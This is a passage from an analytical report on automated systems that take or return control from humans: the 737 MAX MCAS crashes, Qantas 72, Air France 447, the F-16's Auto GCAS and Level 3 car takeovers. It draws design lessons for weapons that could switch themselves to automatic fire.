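2. The pilot could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on the control wheel. (Trimming sets the stabiliser so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling.)
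3. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS lowered the nose again.

Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. If the pilot undid only part of each movement, the rest added up until pulling on the column could no longer hold the nose level.

This was management by exception, with a veto that lasted five seconds. To make the veto last, the pilots had to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches and then trim the aircraft with a hand wheel.

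### Three crews with a false reading

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali fitted a replacement sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, so it read about 21 degrees too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, began at takeoff and continued until landing. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to lower the nose. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, pointed out that the aircraft was diving. After three nose-down commands, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. He later turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. He reported the faulty speed and altitude readings to an engineer, but not the stick shaker or his use of the switches.

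A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as Lion Air 610. The stick shaker activated again, and the crew got the same alerts about speed and altitude. The first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed its radar showed, and searched the handbook for the unreliable airspeed checklist. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes, and the captain raised it each time.

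The captain then asked the first officer to take over, but didn't mention how much he had been trimming. The first officer answered the next commands with short presses of the switch. The captain had kept control while holding the trim setting above about 5 units, but in under a minute the recorded setting fell from 5.4 to 0.3. By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with up to 103 pounds of force. The aircraft hit the sea one minute after he took control, killing all 189 people aboard.

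On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, almost 60 degrees above the right one. This crew used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim motor after the second nose-down command. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling back, and trimming by hand did not work. The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric motor about 32 seconds before impact, so the crew had probably turned it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff. All 157 people aboard died.

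Investigators still disagree about parts of this accident. Ethiopia's final report names only MCAS as the probable cause. The American and French agencies published separate comments, which Flightradar24 calls highly unusual. The NTSB, the American agency, said the sensor failed because something, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane. It also called the finding that crews lacked MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all operators four months earlier. If the NTSB is right on both points, the case against the original design is arguably stronger, because a bird could trigger MCAS and the aircraft crashed even though guidance was available.

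### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

Before the Lion Air crash, neither the flight manual nor pilot training covered MCAS. Indonesia's investigators told the victims' families that this omission had made it harder for crews to respond, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). The investigators also said the assumptions about how pilots would respond were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect".

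Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity. The rating assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the column, and treat continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure. The NTSB report does not define "immediate" in seconds, but it describes how Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor fault that would trigger it. The test pilots therefore felt the column grow heavy but did not face a stick shaker or conflicting speed and altitude readings.

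The Lion Air captain did much of what Boeing expected. He began to trim the nose back up about a second after the first nose-down command ended, and did so again after every later one. He did not recognise a runaway stabiliser, perhaps because the movement stopped whenever he trimmed and then started again.

Another alert might have helped both crews. The 737 MAX was supposed to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differed, but the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. The Lion Air aircraft did not have that indicator.

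### The redesign

Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide in March 2019. When the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, Boeing had changed MCAS in three main ways:

- **Two sensors.** The software compares both readings and does not let MCAS act on a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees.
- **One activation per event.** MCAS can lower the nose once when the angle of attack is high. It cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value, and the pilot's use of the trim switches no longer resets it.
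- **Limited authority.** MCAS stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control to fly the aircraft with the column alone.

The disagreement alert also became standard, pilots received new training, and Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures. A new monitor compares the two flight control computers and stops faulty stabiliser commands.

The first change alone would have kept MCAS from acting in either accident, because the sensors differed by about 20 degrees in one and 59 in the other. The other two limit the damage if a false reading gets past the comparison. The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. Boeing's *737 Updates* emphasises that pilots can still override MCAS at any time. In a sense they could always override the original too,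 by pressing the trim switch, but with the revised system a late or confused response no longer leads to the loss of the aircraft.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people aboard. It had three units that measured speed, altitude, angle of attack and other flight data, so that its computers could detect a fault in one of them. One unit began sending brief false values, or spikes. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit had probably labelled one kind of measurement as another.

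The flight control computers already had a defence against spikes in the angle-of-attack data. If one of the two main values differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This almost always worked, but if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could accept it as real. A high angle of attack suggests a stall, which is corrected by lowering the nose.

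The autopilot disconnected when the spikes began, and the crew received a stream of cautions, stall warnings and overspeed warnings. None of them indicated a problem with the flight controls. Two minutes later, the aircraft pitched down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before he returned it to its altitude. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the aircraft dived again, more gently, and lost another 400 feet.

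The first dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The crew could not tell whether the aircraft would dive again, so they diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

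After the second dive, the crew noticed a message that the aircraft had lost its flight protections. The aircraft did not dive a third time, probably because the software that caused the first two dives was no longer active. The captain flew the rest of the way by hand.

The ATSB found no other case of this flaw affecting an aircraft's path in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. It considered a worse outcome from the flaw very unlikely, and Airbus redesigned the software. The Qantas aircraft already compared three sources, however, so the accident shows that the MAX remedy of comparing sensors helps only if the software handles disagreements correctly. Reviews, simulations and safety assessments in the early 1990s had all missed the flaw.

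### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, another A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people aboard. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two co-pilots were flying. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. European regulators knew of such icing and had decided not to make new probes mandatory, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Work to replace the existing probes had begun two days before the accident.

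France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders:

- **2.10.05:** The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust. The pilot flying says, "I have the controls", and raises the nose. The speed on the left display falls from about 275 knots to 60.
- **2.10.16:** The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds, then mentions "alternate law", the flight control mode that the aircraft has just entered.
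- **2.10.36:** The left speed display is correct again, after 29 seconds. The aircraft is climbing.
- **2.10.51:** A stall warning begins and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying keeps raising the nose.
- **2.11.42:** The captain returns. The aircraft is back at about 35,000 feet, but it is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up.
- **2.14.28:** The recordings end.

In its normal mode, an A330 prevents the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall, a protection that alternate law removes. Removing it was justified, because the computers had lost the speed data it relied on. But the pilots became able to stall the aircraft just as they were also faced with false speeds and a series of messages. AVweb reports that they never mentioned the stall warning or the stall.

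The aircraft returned authority to the pilots without advance notice, although it did indicate the change. The co-pilot read out the name of the new mode 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not act as if he understood what the mode allowed the aircraft to do. Research on mode awareness distinguishes between identifying a mode and understanding it.

The aircraft gave other confusing cues. While the pilot held the nose up, the stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there, which made the stall harder to recover from. When the speed readings became invalid, the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still in a deep stall. When the pilot later lowered the nose, a step toward recovery, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

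The pilots also made serious errors, and AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) lists "inappropriate control inputs" among the official causes. The correct speed returned to the left display within half a minute. If the pilots had kept the nose and engine thrust roughly where they were, the flight would probably have continued. The handover would have been more useful if it had included this instruction and identified the failed speed sensors as the cause, instead of listing the systems that had stopped working. The BEA found that the crew could not diagnose the problem quickly from the messages, and recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning.

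### Comparing the accidents

| | 737 MAX | Qantas 72 | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | False, from one sensor | False, from one of three units | Real loss of speed data |
| Notice | Several alerts, but none about MCAS | Many alerts, but none about the flight controls before the first dive | An immediate alert, with no clear explanation |
| Could the crew reverse the effect? | Briefly with the trim switches, or lastingly with the cutout switches if they acted early enough | Yes, after about two seconds | Yes at first, by lowering the nose |
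| Altitude | About 5,900 feet when Lion Air's first officer took over | 37,000 feet | 35,000 feet |

Altitude matters less than one might expect. The Air France pilots had 35,000 feet and more than four minutes to recover and still crashed, while the crew that survived the fault on the Lion Air aircraft met it soon after takeoff. Air France 447 is also the only one of the four accidents in which the computers reacted to a real problem, so responding to a real problem did not guarantee safety either.

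Reversibility explains more. On the Qantas flight, each false command ended within seconds and the aircraft then responded to the captain's controls, so he could regain control without knowing what had caused the dive. On the 737 MAX, the command kept returning, so crews had to work out what was wrong before they could stop the aircraft from diving. The Air France pilots could have lowered the nose, but they needed to realise they were in a stall to know that they should. Four accidents are too few to separate these factors properly, especially as the crews' training and teamwork also differed.

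### Accidents that protections prevent

Accident reports understate the benefits of automatic protection, because a stall that the software prevents seldom leads to an investigation. Air France 447 is evidence for such protection, since the pilot kept commanding the nose up and the software would have prevented a stall in normal law. When birds stopped both engines of an Airbus A320 over New York in 2009, the captain could pull the stick fully back without stalling, and everyone survived the landing on the Hudson River.

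The accidents that envelope protection has prevented are hard to count reliably, although the US Air Force does count the pilots saved by its fighters' automatic ground-avoidance system. The ATSB's figures allow a rough comparison. In 28 million flight hours, there was one known false activation of this kind, which injured at least 119 people and killed nobody. If the protection prevented even one crash like Air France 447 in the same number of hours, it saved 228 lives, and removing it because of Qantas 72 would have been a mistake.

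The original MCAS had a much worse balance of benefit to harm. It was meant for conditions that airline pilots rarely encounter, and its false activations contributed to 346 deaths in less than five months. But the FAA would not have certified the aircraft without MCAS. It required Boeing to revise the system rather than remove it, so that it acts on better evidence and does less harm when it activates falsely.

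### What this means for a weapon's veto

A weapon that switches itself to automatic fire could repeat the worst feature of the original MCAS, which reactivated after pilots had countered it. Suppose a false track switches a ship's weapon to automatic, and an officer notices and returns it to manual. If the track is still on the screen, the condition for switching is still met, and a badly designed system would return to automatic five seconds later. The officer's veto should last until a person cancels it, or at least until the track has gone. Otherwise the officer would have to keep overriding the system, and someone less familiar with the problem who takes over the watch might fail to do so.

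A cap on the number of automatic shots would be the equivalent of MCAS's limited authority, and it would also help against decoys. It would protect less than the limit on MCAS does, because a pilot can correct one wrong movement of the stabiliser, whereas the harm from one shell hitting an airliner is irreversible.

Requiring two sensors to agree is harder to copy in a weapon. When the MAX's sensors disagree, MCAS stays off and the aircraft flies safely without it, but a ship whose sensors disagree may still have a real missile coming towards it. The two sources would also have to fail independently, unlike the Patriot batteries that appeared to confirm each other's false missile in 2003. Dropping to manual control when data fail is also risky, as Air France 447 showed, because during an attack the crew would have to make the hardest decisions with the worst information.

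Whether people can undo a false trigger can matter more than how often it occurs. In an invented example, one weapon wrongly switches to automatic ten times in a deployment, but its crew cancels 95 per cent of these switches before a shot, so it wrongly fires 0.5 times on average. Another weapon wrongly switches only once but leaves no time to cancel, so it wrongly fires once. This comparison depends on the 95 per cent cancellation rate. Boeing expected crews to stop a false command in time, but only one of the three crews did. At that rate, the first weapon would wrongly fire between six and seven times on average.

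## Auto GCAS: a fighter that takes control to avoid the ground

Since late 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the fighter upright, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. Unlike the original software on the 737 MAX, Auto GCAS has a good record. It is probably the best working example of a machine rightly taking control from a human, which makes it a tempting precedent for weapons.

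Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. This happens when they lose their sense of which way is up, fixate on a target, or pass out in a hard turn because blood drains from the brain. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

Engineers first tried warnings. Burns, whose team worked on Auto GCAS, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems with no change in its accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and conscious pilots got so many premature warnings that they ignored them or switched the systems off.

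### The last moment for a recovery

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a NASA presentation, describes roughly the following cycle, which the aircraft repeats throughout the flight:

1. The computer takes the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation system and looks up the ground ahead in a stored digital map. The system needs no extra sensors.
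2. It reduces that ground to a simple profile by keeping only the highest point in each band of distance.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull and a climb. The prediction allows for the aircraft's weight, load and available thrust.
4. It compares the predicted path with the profile. If the recovery would clear the ground with time to spare, nothing happens. If the margin has almost gone, the autopilot carries out the recovery.

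Separate integrity checks are meant to stop the system from acting on bad data.

A steep dive alone therefore doesn't trigger Auto GCAS, since fighter pilots often dive on purpose. The system acts when an escape is about to become impossible. Engineers measure this by available reaction time, the time left before the recovery must begin. In Skoog's description, the computer requests the recovery at the last instant. Testers wanted that instant to come no earlier than when pilots would choose to pull up, so a competent pilot who has noticed the ground should already have acted.

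Measuring time instead of height makes a large difference. Suppose that an F-16 is diving at 490 knots, that a pilot would pull up with 1.5 seconds left, and that the system would wait until 0.5 seconds were left. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the roll and any safety margin:

| | 45-degree dive | 5-degree dive |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost in a 5-g pull-up | 1,480 feet | 20 feet |
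| Height at which a pilot with 1.5 seconds left pulls up | 2,350 feet | 130 feet |
| Height at which a system with 0.5 seconds left pulls up | 1,770 feet | 55 feet |

A warning set at 1,800 feet would suit the steep dive but go off constantly on a low-level flight, while one set at 60 feet would avoid those nuisance alarms but come too late to help in the steep dive.

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and Airforce Technology reports that they can stop a recovery at any time. The early testers insisted on an override because pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots later changed the testers' minds about whether pilots should always be able to override the system, but the F-16 kept its override.

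The F-16 version also lets a pilot who is disoriented but conscious start the recovery without waiting for the system to act at the last moment. The same manoeuvre can therefore be an operator-invoked or a system-invoked shift, and the system-invoked shift is needed only when the pilot has not started the recovery.

### Preventing collisions comes third

The designers ranked their requirements, and preventing collisions is at the bottom:

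1. **Do no harm.** The system may move the aircraft only if it is reasonably certain that this won't make things worse.
2. **Do not impede the pilot.** It must not interfere with the mission.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

This order follows from the failure of the six warnings. Pilots switch off a system that interrupts them, and it can't protect them once it is off. The order also means that when the computer's data is unreliable, the system should let a pilot crash rather than risk causing a crash.

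To meet the second requirement, testers had to find out what pilots consider a nuisance. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. Pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, so that testers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The system has to act within the "nuisance budget", which is the time between the point at which an automatic recovery would stop annoying the pilot and the last point at which a maximum-performance recovery would clear the ground.

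The method worked across aircraft and dive angles because pilots wanted the same kind of recovery in each case, a late and aggressive one that used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre.

Skoog's test plan began with dives that left at least four seconds of reaction time, then reduced that to three, two and 1.5 seconds, stopping as soon as the crew had had enough. The U.S. Air Force counts more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in the 2010 tests. It says that on the last flight, a NASA pilot flew low among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check for unwanted recoveries.

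### Thirteen airmen and twelve F-16s

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country, call sign Ocho, passed out during a hard manoeuvre on a training flight with the Arizona Air National Guard, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. Auto GCAS started a recovery and rolled the wings level, and as he came round he pulled harder on the stick himself, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. A system that needed his consent could not have saved him, because he was unconscious when the recovery began. That August he met the squadron that had tested Auto GCAS, according to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

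In the latest count, from December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 airmen and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026)). That would be about one aircraft a year. But The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) had already reported 12 F-16s saved in April 2022, so either saves have become rarer or the public figure is out of date. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved.

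The Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin also disagree about what counts as a save. The Safety Center adds three F-22s to the total, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In the June 2020 case, which both accept, a disoriented pilot had rolled the aircraft to 135 degrees of bank in cloud. The system took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and completed the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. In a disputed case from 2016, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered by hand.

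The F-22's version is simpler than the F-16's. Before relying on it, the pilot sets a minimum altitude, which is close to giving a standing authorisation, and the software uses that altitude as the floor regardless of where the ground is.

Auto GCAS can't prevent every crash, partly because it relies on the aircraft's other systems. In December 2023, an F-16 crashed off South Korea after its navigation system and the backup failed in bad weather, though the pilot ejected safely (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024)). In another F-16 crash in South Korea, a partial electrical failure disabled both the navigation system and Auto GCAS within half a minute, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

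Taiwan lost an F-16 that did not have Auto GCAS, along with its pilot, Captain Hsin Po-yi, in January 2026. Focus Taiwan's *Control Yuan orders Air Force to make changes after fatal F-16V crash* (2026) reports that a government watchdog criticised the air force's maintenance and risk management. After the navigation system failed, Hsin had followed another aircraft by sight, lost it in cloud and become disoriented. Auto GCAS is meant to protect disoriented pilots, but the investigators thought it would have been of little direct help with that kind of navigation failure (林, 2026, *F-16年初失事 監委：自動防撞地系統難助於導航系統故障*). A single fault can both disorient the pilot and deprive Auto GCAS of the data it needs. The investigators still urged the air force to fit the system quickly.

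By 2022 Auto GCAS was on all active F-22s, nearly all of the US Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s. The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over that fleet's life. Other services and air forces evidently find its record convincing too. The US Navy is about to install it on its F/A-18E/F Super Hornets and EA-18 Growlers, according to Aviation Week, and Israel is buying it for its F-16s.

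Two gaps in the evidence matter for the comparison with weapons. The often-quoted claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes comes from a design goal based on past accidents, not a rate measured in service. The published lists of saves also have no matching list of unwanted recoveries, so the belief that such recoveries are rare and harmless rests mainly on the test flights.

### Why pilots came to trust it

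Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots trusted Auto GCAS most of all because of its lack of false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen it work repeatedly and because it uses the same recovery manoeuvre that pilots learn to fly. Two arrows on the head-up display move towards each other as the danger grows, so the pilots could see a takeover coming.

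These were experienced testers who could try the system deliberately, and ordinary squadron pilots may see it differently. Mark Skoog, who co-wrote the study, had also managed NASA's work on the project. But the main finding is believable because it matches what pilots did with the earlier warnings.

Too much trust is also a risk. The arrows show a pilot how close the aircraft is to the limit, and Lyons and colleagues worry that some pilots might use them to fly lower and harder than they otherwise would. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights* quotes Hamilton, who tested the F-35 version, warning that a pilot "cannot use Auto GCAS as a crutch". A ship's officer who knew a weapon would fire by itself at the last moment might likewise leave difficult contacts to it.

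### Which conditions carry over to weapons?

Auto GCAS works well because several favourable conditions hold at once. Some of them hold for a weapon too, depending on what it shoots at:

| Condition | Avoiding the ground | Shooting down an incoming missile | Attacking a crewed aircraft or a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazard | Yes, the ground stays where the map shows it | Partly, since missile types are known but the enemy chooses when and how to attack | No, the danger depends on who the people are and what they intend |
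| Near-certain trigger | Yes, while navigation works | Sometimes, if speed and path rule out anything else | No |
| Harmless false activation | Usually, an unneeded climb | Only if the object has nobody aboard and nobody is in the line of fire | No, somebody may die |
| Brief takeover | Yes | Yes, if designers limit it | Yes, if designers limit it |
| Immediate return of control | Yes | Of the weapon, but usually not of the shot | Of the weapon, but usually not of the shot |
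| Operator shares the goal | Yes | Yes, if it really is a missile | Often not |

The last condition explains why Auto GCAS can work without information about the pilot's state of mind. Hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground, so if an aircraft is about to pass the point of no return, the pilot is almost certainly unconscious, confused or looking elsewhere, and the computer can respond the same way in each case. An officer's delay in firing is harder to interpret, because an officer who still hasn't fired when the last useful launch is due may have frozen, or may have decided that the contact is an airliner.

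For an incoming missile, this difficulty is only one of identification. No officer wants a missile to hit the ship, so a machine that correctly identifies one and fires does what the officer would want. But a machine could correctly identify a crewed enemy aircraft or a soldier and still fire when the commander would have held back. The aircraft may be turning for home, and the commander may prefer not to start a war over it. The soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender.

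Returning control to the operator also helps less with a weapon. A pilot who regains control after an unnecessary recovery has an intact aircraft and has lost only the manoeuvre, but a crew cannot undo an unnecessary shot.

Waiting until the last moment also reduces protection much more on a ship than in a fighter. A 5-g pull nearly always works if it starts in time, so Auto GCAS gives up little protection by starting late. Interceptors sometimes miss, so a ship loses protection if it waits until it has time for only one shot. If each interceptor stops a missile 80 per cent of the time and the misses are independent, two shots stop 96 per cent of missiles and one stops 80 per cent, so five times as many get through when the ship waits. A navy that copied the fighter's ranking, which puts doing no harm first and stopping the threat third, would have to accept a similar loss.

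### The case for purely defensive fire

The analogy works best for a weapon like Phalanx with a much stricter rule about targets. Suppose a ship's gun could switch itself to automatic only against an object that is on course to hit the ship within seconds and is flying at a combination of speed and height that no crewed aircraft would use. The gun would fire one burst, check the result and return to manual. The crew could cancel at any point, and the gun would stay off if the radar data were inconsistent.

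Nobody is aboard the target, so a mistaken shot at a harmless uncrewed object only wastes ammunition. The crew wants the gun to do what it is doing. The takeover lasts seconds and comes only after a competent officer would have acted, so it doesn't replace a judgment that anyone could still make. Like Ocho, the sailors asleep on the Stark needed protection from a danger that the people responsible had failed to notice. Someone who accepts that the F-16 should pull up without asking the pilot needs a reason to say that the gun should wait for an absent operator, and the fact that it is a weapon is a weak reason if it destroys only missiles.

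This is a good argument, and the objections to lethal decisions by machines mostly don't apply to it. Its two weak points are the bullets and the narrowness of the rule.

Rogoway (2026), in *Give Fighter Aircraft Automatic Gun Engagement Software To Shoot Down Drones*, proposes letting a fighter's computer carry out the whole gun attack when the target is a slow drone or a simple cruise missile. He notes that the rounds, which often carry explosive, can travel for miles before they land. Even a correct activation can therefore kill someone, which is seldom true of a correct pull-up. In the 1991 Jarrett accident, four rounds from a Phalanx, a gun that was also supposed to be purely defensive, hit a friendly battleship. At sea, the rule would need to require a clear line of fire as well as a certain target.

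The rule's narrowness is harder to fix. A missile at 500 knots and 15 feet above the waves would qualify, because no pilot flies like that. The rule would exclude a drone at 100 knots and 2,000 feet, because helicopters and light aircraft fly that way too, and cheap drones are now a large part of what ships and bases have to stop. Widening the rule to include them would bring crewed aircraft back within it. The rule also depends on an accurate track. The Gettysburg's crew took a returning F/A-18 for a cruise missile, and a gun using the same faulty track could have misidentified it too. The F-16's terrain map is rarely that inaccurate, and no enemy is trying to corrupt it.

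## Automated cars that hand control back to the driver

Some cars can drive themselves on a motorway while the driver watches a film, but the driver has to take over when the car meets something it can't handle. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this Level 3, or conditional automation. A Level 2 car also steers and brakes by itself, but its driver must watch the road the whole time.

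A Level 3 car lowers its own autonomy by issuing a takeover request, an alert that the driver must resume control within a set time. Researchers have timed thousands of people responding to these requests, so this is probably the best-measured system-invoked reduction in autonomy. A weapon can also stop and request a decision from its operator, but how much this helps depends on the quality of the decision.

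### What UN Regulation 157 requires

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the main international rules for these handovers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. A handover works like this:

1. The driver switches the system on with a deliberate action. It can start only if the driver is belted in and available to take over, the conditions are suitable, and a self-check finds no fault.
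2. While the car drives, it monitors the driver. It must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.
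3. The car issues the same demand when it detects a fault or an event it can't handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. If it knows about the event in advance, it must ask early enough to stop before the event even if nobody responds.
4. The car keeps driving during the handover. It shuts off any film on its built-in screens, and within four seconds it must make the demand more insistent.
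5. The driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is enough only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead.
6. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, on the hard shoulder if it is able to change lanes and otherwise in its own lane. The driver must restart the engine before using the system again.

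After a severe fault, the car may begin to stop at once.

Under these rules, a car travelling at 130 km/h would have to demand that the driver take over at least 520 metres before a known event, assuming it held its speed until it began braking. It would cover about 360 metres in the ten seconds before braking and another 160 metres while braking at 4 m/s², the normal limit for the manoeuvre.

If a crash is imminent, the regulation requires the car itself to brake, at full power if necessary, or swerve, rather than leave the emergency to the driver. Air France 447's autopilot, by contrast, disconnected first and left the pilots to work out why. The regulation also bars the car from dropping into a lesser mode that still steers or controls speed continuously. This prevents a trap like the one at Bangalore, because the driver never has to work out which part of the task the car is still doing.

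The timing rules come from the version that took effect in January 2023 and still appear to apply. *UN R157*, GlobalAutoRegs' running list of amendments, includes four supplements that a UN forum has adopted since then, the latest in June 2025. Their descriptions cover topics such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, but not the time a driver gets to take back control. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation, including Germany, Japan and the UK but not the United States or China.

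On 24 June 2026, the same forum adopted a separate regulation for cars that need no driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if regulators have approved them under the new rules.

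### How quickly drivers respond

Drivers take over from an automated car in 2.72 seconds on average, according to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. Takeover time was measured from the request, or from the hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 2.72 seconds is the mean of 520 average times, each for one group of drivers in one condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

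Comparisons within the studies show what changed the response time:

- Holding a phone or tablet added about 1.3 seconds.
- Having a longer time budget also added about 1.3 seconds, so drivers used some of any extra time before acting.
- Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they took over.
- A sound or vibration saved about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual request, though few studies tested this.

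Age made no consistent difference.

The average time drivers take to resume control is a poor guide to how much time a car should allow them. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some drivers may have taken much longer than their group's mean, and that collisions are outliers. If 95 drivers in 100 respond within five seconds, the average looks reassuring, but a car that allows only five seconds gives the other five drivers too little time.

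Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how much drivers' response times vary when nothing is urgent. In a simulator, 26 people either read a newspaper or monitored the automation, and took control when prompted. Their response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 mph, the car would have travelled about 60 metres before the fastest response and 800 metres before the slowest. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

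The slowest drivers may have seen no reason to hurry. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the median response comes 2.1 to 3.5 seconds later without time pressure than with it. Even so, a car that began to stop after ten seconds, the earliest Regulation 157 normally allows, would have been braking long before the slowest driver took over. Stanton advised designers to accommodate the full range of drivers rather than the mean or median.

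Simulator results may also be misleading. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review published in the journal Human Factors in 2026, covers 100 articles and cites 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. Drivers took over in only about 1.1 seconds on average. However, drivers testing a new car probably expect to intervene, unlike an owner halfway through a film.

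### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

These figures show when drivers acted, but not what they understood. Liang and colleagues explain that some researchers stop timing once the driver is physically ready, for example with both hands back on the wheel. That time hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. Others stop timing at the first conscious input, which they usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way down. Even that is only an indirect measure of understanding, since a startled driver can brake hard without knowing what is ahead.

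An early experiment shows that drivers can take back control quickly but poorly. For *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues had 32 BMW employees ride in a simulated car at 120 km/h while working on a visual puzzle. The vehicle in front swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and a takeover request sounded. Half of the participants had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and the other half had seven. A comparison group drove the same route by hand, with no warning sound.

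| | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| First deliberate steering | 2.3 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Mean acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Mean acceleration in the comparison group | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

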